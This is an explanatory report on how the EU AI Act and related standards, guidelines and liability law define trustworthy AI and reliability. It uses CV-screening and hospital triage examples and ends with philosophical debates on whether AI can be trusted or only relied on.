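# Trustworthy AI in the EU AI Act: legal requirements and technical reliability

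## The EU AI Act: how it works and when it applies

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Because it is a regulation, it directly binds companies and authorities in every member state. Its rules take effect in stages. In July 2026 legislators postponed the most demanding rules, those for "high-risk" systems, to December 2027 and August 2028.

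*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up edition by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the full current text of the Act. Under Article 1, the Act aims to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI and to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The word "trustworthy" draws on seven principles that a Commission expert group published in 2019. For high-risk systems, the Act turns this aim into duties, including an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness. Engineers approach the same concern through reliability, which they measure by error rates, failure rates and performance under stated conditions. Comparing the legal duties with these measures requires knowing whom the Act binds, which systems it covers and when it applies.

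### Models, systems and errors

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function whose internal numbers a computer has adjusted to fit a set of examples, called the training data. A system is the model together with the software, settings and interface around it. The Act mainly regulates systems, which Article 3 describes as machine-based, autonomous to some degree, and able to infer from their input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The distinction matters in practice because a company can change how often a system errs by adjusting one setting, without changing the model.

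Test data are examples that the developer uses for an independent check of the system's performance before it goes on sale.

Many systems sort cases into two groups, such as applicants worth interviewing and the rest. A false positive is a case that the system wrongly puts in the group it is meant to find, such as an unsuitable applicant who gets an interview. A false negative is a case that the system wrongly leaves out of that group, such as a suitable applicant who is screened out. Interviewing an unsuitable applicant wastes an hour of the employer's time, but a suitable applicant who is screened out loses a chance at the job and may never learn of the error.

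### Four levels of risk

Article 3 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The European Commission's public overview of the law, *AI Act*, distinguishes four levels of risk.

The highest risk tier consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. High-risk systems come next, and companies may sell them only if they meet a long list of requirements. The third tier covers systems that require transparency. For instance, a chatbot's users must be told that they are dealing with a machine, and providers of systems that generate images or text must mark the output as artificial. All other systems carry minimal or no risk, and the Act imposes almost no requirements on them beyond a general duty on companies to support their staff's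 understanding of AI.

The Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The duties in that chapter apply to the model's developer, regardless of how others later use the model.

### The two routes to high risk

The first route to high-risk status depends on the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, which include those on toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions: it is a product covered by one of these laws or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The Commission's example is an AI application in robot-assisted surgery. Since the 2026 amendment, software that only assists the user, optimises performance or adds convenience does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health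 or safety.

The Act's requirements do not apply directly to some products on the list, namely cars, aircraft, trains and, since July 2026, machinery. Instead, each sector's own rules are to impose these requirements on manufacturers.

The second route to high-risk status depends on how a system is used. Annex III names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. It lists particular uses within each area, so a system is not high-risk merely because a school or a hospital runs it. A provider can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for a human assessment. The provider must document that reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The exemption does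 not apply to systems that profile people.

On both routes, whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider specifies in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. The same text classifier can therefore be high-risk in a product that sorts job applications and almost free of obligations in one that sorts customer complaints.

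### Provider and deployer

The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority for anything other than private purposes. A software company is typically the provider, and the bank, hospital or employer that buys the software is the deployer. The Act covers providers anywhere in the world that sell into the EU. It also covers providers and deployers outside the EU when someone uses the system's output in the EU. It does not cover military or national security uses.

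The provider has most of the duties for high-risk systems. A deployer takes over these duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk. For example, an employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants can become a provider.

### What a high-risk system must achieve

Articles 9 to 15 set out the central requirements. Under Article 8, providers must meet them, taking into account the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

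- Article 9, risk management: the provider identifies and reduces risks throughout the system's life, until it judges those that remain acceptable.
- Article 10, data: training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, and the provider must examine them for bias.
- Article 11, technical documentation: before sale the provider writes down the evidence that the system complies.
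- Article 12, record-keeping: the system must be able to log events automatically.
- Article 13, transparency: deployers must receive instructions that state the system's purpose, limits and expected accuracy.
- Article 14, human oversight: people must be able to monitor the system, override its output and stop it.
- Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity: the system must reach an appropriate level of all three and perform consistently throughout its life.

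None of these articles sets a specific error rate. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds", which the provider must choose beforehand to suit the system's intended purpose.

### The product-safety method

The Act omits these numbers because it follows the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common method for regulating products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. The Act extends that method to software used to evaluate people.

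Legislators first set essential requirements, which state the results a product must achieve without giving technical detail. European standards organisations then supply the detail in harmonised standards. Providers do not have to follow these standards, but once the EU's Official Journal has cited one, authorities presume that a system that follows it meets the requirements it covers (the "presumption of conformity"). Harmonised standards for most of the Act's requirements are still being prepared.

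The next step is the conformity assessment, the procedure for demonstrating that the system meets the requirements. Depending on the product, the provider carries it out alone or with a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the task. The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity, by which it assumes responsibility, and affixes the CE marking. The marking is the provider's own statement that the product conforms, not an award from a public authority.

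Authorities get involved mainly after a system has been sold. National market surveillance authorities can demand documentation and act against systems that do not comply. The provider must also keep collecting information on how its systems perform in use, and correct, withdraw or recall any that turn out not to conform.

### One CV-screening tool from design to use

Suppose a company builds a tool that reads job applications, scores each applicant and shows recruiters the top twenty. The company is the provider, and the employers who buy the tool are its deployers.

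Annex III lists AI systems for analysing and filtering job applications and for evaluating candidates, and the European Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk system. The company cannot avoid this classification by arguing that the tool only prepares a recruiter's decision. Scoring people on how well they are likely to work is profiling under EU data protection law, and a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

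The company now works through Articles 9 to 15. It might find in its risk analysis that the tool marks down applicants with career breaks because few past recruits had them, which puts parents at a disadvantage. It examines the training data for such patterns. It decides in advance which errors to measure and how many to tolerate, for example what share of suitable applicants the tool may miss. Then it runs the tool on test data, records the results in the technical documentation and declares the accuracy in the instructions for use. It also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing and later changes.

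Article 43 requires internal control for recruitment tools, which means the company assesses conformity itself, without a notified body. Nobody outside the company has to check its test results before the first employer uses the tool. The company signs a declaration of conformity, which it must keep for ten years, adds a digital CE marking and registers the tool in the EU database.

The employer has duties too. It must follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent people and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. It must tell applicants that they are subject to a high-risk system. Before using the tool on current staff, it must inform them and their representatives. If it has reason to think the tool presents a risk, it must suspend use and alert the provider and the authority. The Act counts breaches of the rules that protect fundamental rights as "serious incidents",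 alongside deaths and serious damage to property, so a discriminatory tool could cause one without physical harm. If the company later makes a change to the tool that it had not planned for and that affects compliance, the tool needs a new assessment.

### The timetable after the 2026 amendment

The duties in that example do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI), postponed them. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, according to the law firm Cooley. The dates are now as follows:

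| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, the duty on AI literacy and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models; rules on notified bodies, governance and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency for chatbots and artificial content; the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models |
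| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban, on AI that produces non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking of artificial content by generative systems on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the stand-alone uses in Annex III, sixteen months later than planned |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for systems in products under Annex I, twelve months later than planned |

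Everything in the table down to the row for December 2026 already applies. The remaining part, which contains Articles 9 to 15 and their legal duty of accuracy and robustness, does not yet apply.

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) gives the reasons for the delay in its recitals, the explanatory preamble. The technical standards, national authorities and assessment arrangements were all late. Companies would have had to show that they met requirements such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy without an agreed way of showing it. The legislators judged that the added costs would have been too high to justify keeping the original date.

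Critics object that the extra time did not change the substance of the Act. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the demands on high-risk systems are excessive and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and only gave the EU more time. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) likewise advises companies that the underlying obligations remain unchanged. The core duties of accuracy, robustness and human oversight do read as they did in 2024, but the European Parliament and Council had declared that they wanted to ease compliance without lowering the level of protection. Whether leaving these duties unchanged counts as a failure depends on whether one thought the requirements too heavy to begin with.

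The amendment as a whole is more than cosmetic, because legislators took machinery out of the Act's direct reach, narrowed the notion of a safety component and added a ban. The postponement also has a lasting effect because, under Article 111, the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after they start to apply. One lawful sale before that date extends this exemption to later copies of the same type and model. An unchanged CV-screening tool first sold in November 2027 could thus stay on the market for years without having to meet Articles 9 to 15. Under the original timetable, it would have had to comply from its first day on sale. The exemption is not permanent for systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

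The time may not be enough. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, only one of the awaited standards had appeared by then, and it covers the provider's quality management, not the accuracy or robustness of the system.

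## Trustworthy AI as laws and standards define it

### An aim without a definition

Article 1 and the opening recital of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) both include the aim of "trustworthy" AI. When the European Parliament and Council amended Article 1 in July 2026, they replaced one point in its second paragraph and did not change this aim.

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines seventy terms, but not "trust", "trustworthy", "accuracy", "robustness" or "reliability". The closest is "performance", which means a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. "Reliable" and "robust" occur once, in the definition of real-world testing, where they describe the data that a test should yield.

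The recitals of the EU AI Act use "trustworthy" in more than one sense. Recital 3 mentions national rules to make AI "trustworthy and safe", and Recital 8 refers to "secure, trustworthy and ethical AI". These phrases suggest that safety and ethics are separate from trustworthiness. Recital 64 comes closest to a working definition. It says the mandatory requirements on high-risk systems are there to mitigate risks and "to ensure a high level of trustworthiness". On that reading, a trustworthy system is one that meets Articles 8 to 15. But a "high level" implies a scale, and Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, points out that the Act gives no way to work out a level of trustworthiness from the components of trustworthiness.

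The Act does not define "trustworthy AI", but this has limited legal effect because the Act contains no duty to be trustworthy. A provider can only be in breach of specific requirements, such as those in Article 10 or Article 15. The term can still affect how courts interpret those articles, because EU courts read a provision in the light of the law's purpose. A judge deciding what level of accuracy is "appropriate" may therefore turn to the aim in Article 1, and then to the document that set out what "trustworthy AI" means.

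### The guidelines of 2019

The High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent group that the Commission set up in June 2018, wrote that document. It issued a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) describes trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, in both a technical and a social sense.

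Ferrario traces how the group turned these three words into something developers could use. The group derived four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. It then translated them into seven requirements, which it linked to methods for checking a system. It concentrated on ethics and robustness and largely set aside the "lawful" component. The Act has since turned material from the group's ethical guidance into law.

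The requirement in the guidelines closest to engineering is "technical robustness and safety". A system should be secure, have a fallback plan in case something goes wrong, and be "accurate, reliable and reproducible". Article 15 of the Act instead requires systems to perform "consistently" throughout their life, without using the word "reliability".

In response to the draft, Loi asked in *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework* what "trustworthy" adds to "reliable" or "ethical", and whether the AI or the people behind it should deserve trust. The final guidelines apply the term to both the AI system and all the people and processes around it, which settles the second question. They contain no comparable answer to the first, and that objection has never quite gone away. The seven requirements already include reliability and ethics, and "trustworthy" is mostly a collective name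 for the list.

### ALTAI, the self-assessment list

In July 2020, the High-Level Expert Group on AI published the *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), a questionnaire based on the seven requirements. The group had first run a trial that included fifty in-depth interviews with companies. The questionnaire is meant for a team of developers, data scientists, buyers, lawyers, managers and the staff who will work with the system. Before answering it, the team should assess the system's effects on fundamental rights. The Act later made such an assessment compulsory for some deployers, mainly public bodies and private companies that provide public services.

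Some of the questions are close to what a safety engineer would ask, such as whether low accuracy could have damaging consequences, whether the developer has planned for faults (for example, by running a duplicate system), and whether there is a stop button. Others concern whether users might rely on the system too much or become attached to it. The list also comes close to linking trust and reliability when it defines dependability as the ability to deliver services that "can justifiably be trusted".

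However, ALTAI has no pass mark. One question is whether the developer has a process to measure and assess risks continuously. The company with the CV-screening tool could truthfully answer yes whether its tool missed 2% or 40% of suitable applicants. Organisations may also choose the questions they consider relevant. The High-Level Expert Group on AI therefore does not guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the seven requirements. A team can use ALTAI to find what it has overlooked, but a completed list gives outsiders only weak evidence that the system meets the requirements.

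Part of the difficulty is that the requirements describe qualities, while developers build components. In *Bridging the AI Trustworthiness Gap between Functions and Norms*, Di Scala, Lathouwers and van Bekkum (2025) argue that the terms in ALTAI's glossary leave too much room for interpretation. They propose a shared vocabulary that would link each component's function to the requirements it helps or harms. For example, a recommender system may support robustness by giving consistent results but worsen bias by relying on items that are already popular. Improving one quality on the list can therefore worsen another, and the list does not rank them. The proposal is still an outline, and Di Scala and colleagues do not want it used as a stamp of approval.

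### From seven requirements to binding articles

Recital 27 of the EU AI Act lists the seven requirements as "non-binding ethical principles". In its negotiating position of June 2023, the European Parliament proposed an article requiring everyone covered by the Act to make their best efforts to follow six general principles taken from the guidelines. The final Act has no such article, but much of the proposed wording survives in Recital 27, which explains the same six principles and only names the seventh, accountability.

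A requirement from the 2019 guidelines therefore binds a provider only if an article of the Act, or another law, repeats it. The table shows the main correspondences between the guidelines and the Act for high-risk systems.

| Requirement of 2019 | Main binding rules in the Act | Left to voluntary codes or other laws |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14: people can monitor, override and stop the system. Article 26: deployers assign competent staff | Preventing users' emotional attachment to a system |
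| Technical robustness and safety | Article 15: appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 9: risk management | Reproducible results |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10: quality of training, validation and test data | Privacy itself, under EU data protection law |
| Transparency | Article 13: instructions for deployers. Article 50: disclosure of chatbots and artificial content. Article 86: explanation of certain decisions to the person affected | Openness about the provider's business model |
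| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10: examination of data for bias. Article 16: accessibility for people with disabilities | Diverse design teams and consultation of affected groups; unequal treatment as such, under equality law |
| Societal and environmental well-being | No general requirement | Energy use, sustainability and effects on society |
| Accountability | Articles 11, 12 and 17: documentation, logs and quality management. Articles 72 and 73: monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents | Compensation, under liability law |

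Ferrario writes that Articles 8 to 15 implement the seven requirements. That is fair for most of them but overstates the coverage of societal and environmental well-being, which the Act addresses only briefly. Article 1 mentions environmental protection, serious harm to the environment counts as a serious incident, and developers of general-purpose models must document how much energy a model consumes. A high-risk system can meet every requirement in Articles 8 to 15 however much electricity it uses.

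Some of the Act's duties also fall outside the guidelines' seven headings. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) sorts the duties for high-risk systems under those headings to attach a practical check to each duty, but it had to add four more: quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. All four concern how a provider works and what it writes down. The guidelines mostly described what a good system is like, but an authority that enforces a law also needs someone to hold responsible and a file to inspect.

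Buscemi and colleagues distinguish controls, such as a documented procedure for human override, from tests, such as exposing the system to extreme inputs. All seven checks they list under human oversight are controls, while most of those under robustness are tests. These two requirements can therefore rest on quite different kinds of evidence, even though both appear in the guidelines' single list of seven requirements.

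### What became voluntary

Article 95 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission's AI Office and the member states to encourage and facilitate voluntary codes of conduct. Some codes are meant to extend the high-risk requirements to systems that are not high-risk, such as the classifier that sorts customer complaints. Others may cover any system, high-risk or not, and address the ethics guidelines, environmental sustainability, AI literacy, inclusive design and the protection of vulnerable people, which the binding articles leave out or only touch on.

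In *Recital 165*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, legislators hoped that companies would involve trade unions, consumer organisations and researchers in design, and seek gender balance in their development teams. The codes should have clear objectives and "key performance indicators" to measure what signatories achieve.

The CV-screening company must therefore examine its data for bias, but it need not consult job applicants or trade unions while designing the tool. It can ignore Article 95 and still lawfully affix the CE marking. Signing a code can have some legal effect in consumer markets, because under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a trader that claims to be bound by a code and breaks a firm commitment in it may be misleading consumers. The directive would not help employers who buy recruitment software, since they are not consumers.

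### Definitions outside the Act

The shortest definition comes from the international standards organisations ISO and IEC. Their 2022 AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations "in a verifiable way". The definition has no fixed list of properties because the ones that matter depend on the product and the setting. A system that works well does not qualify if nobody can check its performance. The definition's weakness is that it gives no rule for choosing between stakeholders whose expectations differ. Recruiters may expect a short list of good candidates, and applicants may expect a fair reading of their CVs. A tool can verifiably satisfy the recruiters and fail the applicants. The standard is also only a vocabulary and sets no requirements, so a provider cannot comply with the Act by following it.

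In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. In it, trustworthy AI has seven characteristics:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

NIST lists seven characteristics, the same number as the European list, but it gives one of them priority. It treats "valid and reliable" as a necessary condition and draws it as the base for the others. (Engineers define "reliable" more strictly, for a stated time and under stated conditions.) A recruitment tool that protects privacy and explains its scores still fails this condition if the scores do not predict who can do the job. In the European guidelines, accuracy and reliability are parts of one requirement out of seven, with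 no special rank. Unlike the guidelines, NIST has no separate characteristic for human oversight or for the environment.

The NIST list is also open to political revision. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. The plan did not propose changes to validity or reliability.

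The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted principles for trustworthy AI in 2019 and updated them in 2024. The five principles, which are not legally binding, are inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. Under the fourth, systems should be "robust, secure and safe" throughout their life and function appropriately in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions. Under the fifth, "AI actors", meaning the organisations and people who develop, deploy or operate a system, are accountable according to their role and the state of the art.

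Article 12 of the Council of Europe's convention on AI, titled "Reliability", requires each party to take measures, "as appropriate", to promote the reliability of AI systems and "trust in their outputs". These measures could include requirements on quality and security. The article does not define reliability, and it binds states, which decide what to require of companies. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, but the EU was among the first to sign the convention when signing began in September 2024. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members.

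South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. Its full title refers to establishing a foundation of trust, and it aims at AI with *anjeonseong* (safety) and *sinroeseong*, which can mean either "reliability" or "trustworthiness". English versions differ in which word they use, although European and American texts distinguish between the two. To secure both qualities, operators of "high-impact" AI, a category that includes hiring and loan decisions, must have a risk management plan, a plan for explaining results as far as technically possible, a plan for protecting users, human supervision, and documents proving that these measures are in place. The government has announced a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

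### The safety that a person is entitled to expect

Neither the Act nor any of these texts entitles an injured person to compensation. The European Union left that to liability law, and under Recital 9 of the Act, existing rights to compensation for defective products remain fully applicable. Those rights were based on a 1985 directive, which a new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, replaces for products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must write the new rules into national law by that date.

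The directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is "entitled to expect" or that EU or national law requires. The injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but need not prove that the manufacturer was careless.

To decide what safety a person is "entitled" to expect, a court considers what the public at large may reasonably expect, not one buyer's high hopes or low opinion of the product. The court weighs, among other things, the product's instructions, its foreseeable use, the needs of the people it is meant for and its ability to keep learning after sale. If a product is meant to prevent damage, the court also considers any failure to do so.

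In 2015, the Court of Justice of the European Union applied such expectations to pacemakers and implanted defibrillators from product groups with a raised risk of failure. It ruled, under the 1985 directive, that a device could be defective because it belonged to such a group, even if nobody had found a fault in that particular device. Patients depend on these implants to survive and may therefore expect a very high level of safety. The judgment made a product group's failure statistics relevant to a single patient's claim, although it did not define the expected level of safety as a number.

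Under the directive, a court must also presume that a product is defective if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement, such as one in the AI Act, that was meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The manufacturer can rebut this presumption. However, a product that meets every applicable requirement may still be defective.

### System, provider or expectation

These texts use similar words for different things. Some describe a property of the system, some the conduct of the people responsible for it, and some an expectation the system has to meet. Several do more than one, so the table gives the main emphasis of each.

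| Text | Key words | What it mainly defines | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines of 2019 | "lawful, ethical and robust" | Properties of the system, with some duties for the people around it | Voluntary |
| AI Act, Articles 8 to 15 | "appropriate level" | Properties of the system and conduct of the provider | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | "in a verifiable way" | Stakeholders' expectations | Voluntary |
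| NIST framework | "valid and reliable" | Properties of the system | Voluntary |
| OECD principles | "robust, secure and safe" | Properties of the system and conduct of "AI actors" | Non-binding |
| Council of Europe, Article 12 | "trust in their outputs" | Conduct of states | Binding on parties once the convention is in force |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | safety and *sinroeseong* | Conduct of the operator | In force since January 2026 |
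| Product Liability Directive | "entitled to expect" | Expectations of the public | For products marketed after 9 December 2026 |

In *The Legal Life of Trust*, the legal scholar Angel considers the emphasis on the system a mistake. In earlier debates on privacy and online platforms, trust concerned companies, which have a legal identity and can have obligations. With "trustworthy AI", policymakers applied the term to the product instead. Angel grants that this promises practical benefits, because people can standardise and audit technical properties, but objects that it treats vulnerability as exposure to technical error and obscures the power of the companies behind the systems.

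The criticism fits the NIST list better than it fits the AI Act, because the Act labels the system but places duties on its provider and deployer, and authorities fine companies. The criticism still applies to the Act in that Articles 8 to 15 concern one system at a time. A provider that dominates the market for recruitment software therefore faces the same requirements as one with three customers, although a flaw in the dominant tool could shut an applicant out of most jobs in a sector.

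Ferrario proposes going further in the direction that Angel opposes. Each system would have a "trustworthiness profile" of documented commitments on matters such as accuracy, fairness and explanation, and a function would combine the system's results on these into one level of trustworthiness that auditors could track over time. This would give Recital 64's "high level" a definite meaning. It would also require someone to decide how much fairness makes up for a loss of accuracy, and a single figure could stay steady while one component got worse. NIST's framework partly avoids that problem, because under it no amount of privacy or transparency can compensate for a system that is not valid and reliable.

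### One triage system under several definitions

A case from Ferrario shows why the choice of definition matters. Software in a hospital's emergency department sorts patients into high and low priority. Then a respiratory disease spreads, mainly among older people, and the new patients no longer resemble those in the data used to develop the software.

Suppose that before sale the provider set a limit of 5% on false negatives, meaning urgent patients whom the system ranks as low priority. In testing, the system missed 30 of 1,000 urgent patients, or 3%. During the outbreak, 200 of every 1,000 urgent patients have the new disease, and the system misses 20 of them, or 10%. It still misses 3% of the other 800, or 24 patients, so in total it misses 44 of every 1,000, or 4.4%.

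The system meets the limit that the provider set, so it passes if trustworthiness is measured as a property of the system. The provider's conduct may pass too. If the provider has a risk plan, human supervision and complete records, it has done most of what a law like South Korea's requires. Under the ISO/IEC definition, whether the system is trustworthy depends on whose expectations count. The hospital expected no more than 5% and can verify that it got this, but nobody recorded what the patients expected.

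Suppose one of the 20 patients waits too long and suffers permanent lung damage. Under the Product Liability Directive, the 5% limit does not settle whether the system is defective, because the provider chose that limit. A court would consider whether a tool meant to find urgent cases is as safe as people are entitled to expect if it misses one in ten patients with a recognisable disease. It could well find the system defective. The provider might reply that nobody could have discovered the problem, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. That defence must hold for the whole period in which the provider controls the product. In Ferrario's case, the provider was retraining the system on new hospital data for about a month, so it would have trouble arguing that it could not have known about the problem.

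The AI Act is less definite here than either the provider's own limit or the directive. Article 15 sets no figure to compare with the 4.4%. Article 10 requires representative data, but old data cannot include a new disease. The Act's clearest duty is for the provider to monitor and correct the system after sale.

The liability test is not the strictest in every case. The CV-screening tool that marks down applicants with career breaks raises problems under Article 10 of the Act and the 2019 fairness requirement. But a rejected parent would have no claim under the Product Liability Directive, which covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, and leaves discrimination and purely financial loss to other laws.

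## Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Loi asked the expert group what "trustworthy" adds to "reliable". Philosophers had long been asking a similar question about people, namely what trusting someone adds to relying on them. Reliance is acting on the expectation that something will work or that someone will behave in a certain way. Trust includes that expectation and something more, though philosophers disagree about what. Trustworthiness means deserving trust. An honest and capable doctor is trustworthy even if a patient does not believe the doctor.

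### Disappointment and betrayal

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), and much of the later debate starts from that distinction. Her example was Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used them as a clock. If he had overslept one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because they had only relied on his habit and he owed them nothing.

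Baier describes trust as reliance on another person's goodwill. Someone who trusts gives another person the power to do harm and expects that person not to use it. Baier illustrates reliance without trust with a local shop where somebody has poisoned food on the shelves. Customers who no longer trust the people around them may still shop there because they have nowhere else to buy food. They rely on the guards to frighten off poisoners and on the shopkeeper's wish for profit.

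Katherine Hawley, another philosopher, rejected the appeal to goodwill. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* explains that, for Hawley, trust differs from reliance because the trusted person has made a commitment. Suppose a colleague regularly brings too much lunch to work and you come to count on the leftovers. If the colleague eats everything one day, you have no complaint, because nobody promised you lunch. The colleague is an unreliable source of food but is not untrustworthy. In *How To Be Trustworthy*, a review of Hawley's book, Lewendon-Evans notes that Hawley also uses commitment to explain distrust and betrayal.

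Hawley's account suits regulation better than Baier's because an authority can read what a company promised and check whether it kept those promises, but can hardly inspect the company's goodwill.

### Well-placed trust

The sensible aim is to trust the trustworthy and refuse trust to everyone else. Politicians often say that society needs more trust, which the philosopher Onora O'Neill calls a stupid aim in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*. People who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff had too much trust, while parents who refused the measles vaccine, an example from another of O'Neill's talks, had too little.

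That requires a judgement about a particular matter. O'Neill would look for competence, honesty and reliability, and might trust a teacher to teach children to read but not to drive the school minibus. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (2025) argues similarly that people should trust a system with the tasks it was trained for and distrust its ability to go beyond them. The emergency department in Ferrario's example had good grounds to rely on the triage system for familiar illnesses, but not for a new one.

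O'Neill also points out that nobody can produce trust directly, because other people give it. A company can only be trustworthy and offer usable evidence that it is. O'Neill's example is a shop that takes back socks without asking questions, which makes it vulnerable to its customers. By the same reasoning, a software company that refunds employers when its tool misses an agreed target gives them better evidence of its trustworthiness than one that advertises "trustworthy AI".

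### Ryan's argument against trusting AI

The expert group's guidelines of 2019 applied trust to the technology as well as to the people and organisations around it. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, accepts that people can trust the people and organisations but argues that they cannot trust the technology. The argument runs as follows:

1. Only something that people can trust can be trustworthy.
2. Trust requires more than a confident prediction. The trusted party must act out of goodwill, or must have a commitment for which others can hold it responsible.
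3. AI has no goodwill, because it feels nothing and does not care that someone is counting on it.
4. AI cannot bear responsibility, so blame for a failure belongs to the people who built or used it.
5. People can therefore rely on AI but cannot trust it, and the phrase "trustworthy AI" is a mistake.

Ryan grants that AI can meet several conditions of trust, since people can have confidence in a system, the system can be competent, and its users can be vulnerable to its errors. Some theorists, who hold what Ryan calls the "rational account", consider these conditions sufficient and treat trust as a prediction from past behaviour. Ryan replies with the philosopher Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats female staff well only out of fear of legal sanctions. The women can predict the employer's behaviour accurately, yet it would be odd to say that they trust the employer.

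A provider that meets Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act only because it fears a fine is in the same position as Potter's employer. The law has then secured reliable conduct but not trustworthiness in Ryan's sense. Regulators may be content with that, since the applicant or patient gets the same protection either way. Ryan would rename the goal "reliable AI" and reserve trust for organisations and the people in them.

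### Replies to Ryan

Most of the replies attack the second premise. *Trustworthy AI*, a response to critics, appeals to ordinary speech. People say they trust a new, well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's old one that has not passed a safety test in years. If trust requires the possibility of betrayal, these people are all wrong, and the theory's defenders have to explain why the mistake is so common. This is a fair point about how people use the word, but it is weak evidence about the concept, because people can say they trust both cars and friends and still feel betrayed only by their friends.

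Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp offer a fuller alternative, which *Beyond the algorithm* summarises. On their account, something is trustworthy if it is disposed to meet its obligations, and it doesn't need goodwill. An artefact's obligations come from its functions, some of which come from the designer's intentions and others from a history of successful performance. A function set by the designer resembles the Act's "intended purpose", which makes the account attractive to lawyers. The account is less helpful to people whose interests the designer ignored. If a company designs a CV-screening tool to find people like those it hired before, the tool can fulfil its function while marking down parents.

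Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, replace motives with "contracts", by which they mean any explicit or implicit expectation about what a system will do. Their definitions are as follows:

- An AI model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it.
- A person trusts the model with respect to that contract if the person believes this and accepts being vulnerable to the model's actions. Without a perceived risk there is no trust.
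- The trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. In principle, making the model worse would then reduce the person's trust.

On this view, each of the seven requirements of 2019 can serve as a contract, and a system may fulfil some of these contracts but not others. The definitions also separate warranted trust from trust that is right only by luck. A doctor who trusts a diagnostic tool because its screen looks professional has unwarranted trust even if the tool is excellent, since the doctor would also trust a bad tool with the same screen.

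An explanation also changes what it means to trust a model to be correct. Suppose a credit-scoring model is right for half of all applicants, and an explanation shows that it is right for 80% of applicants with long credit histories and 20% of an equally large group without them. The model has not improved, but the loan officer now knows when to use its score.

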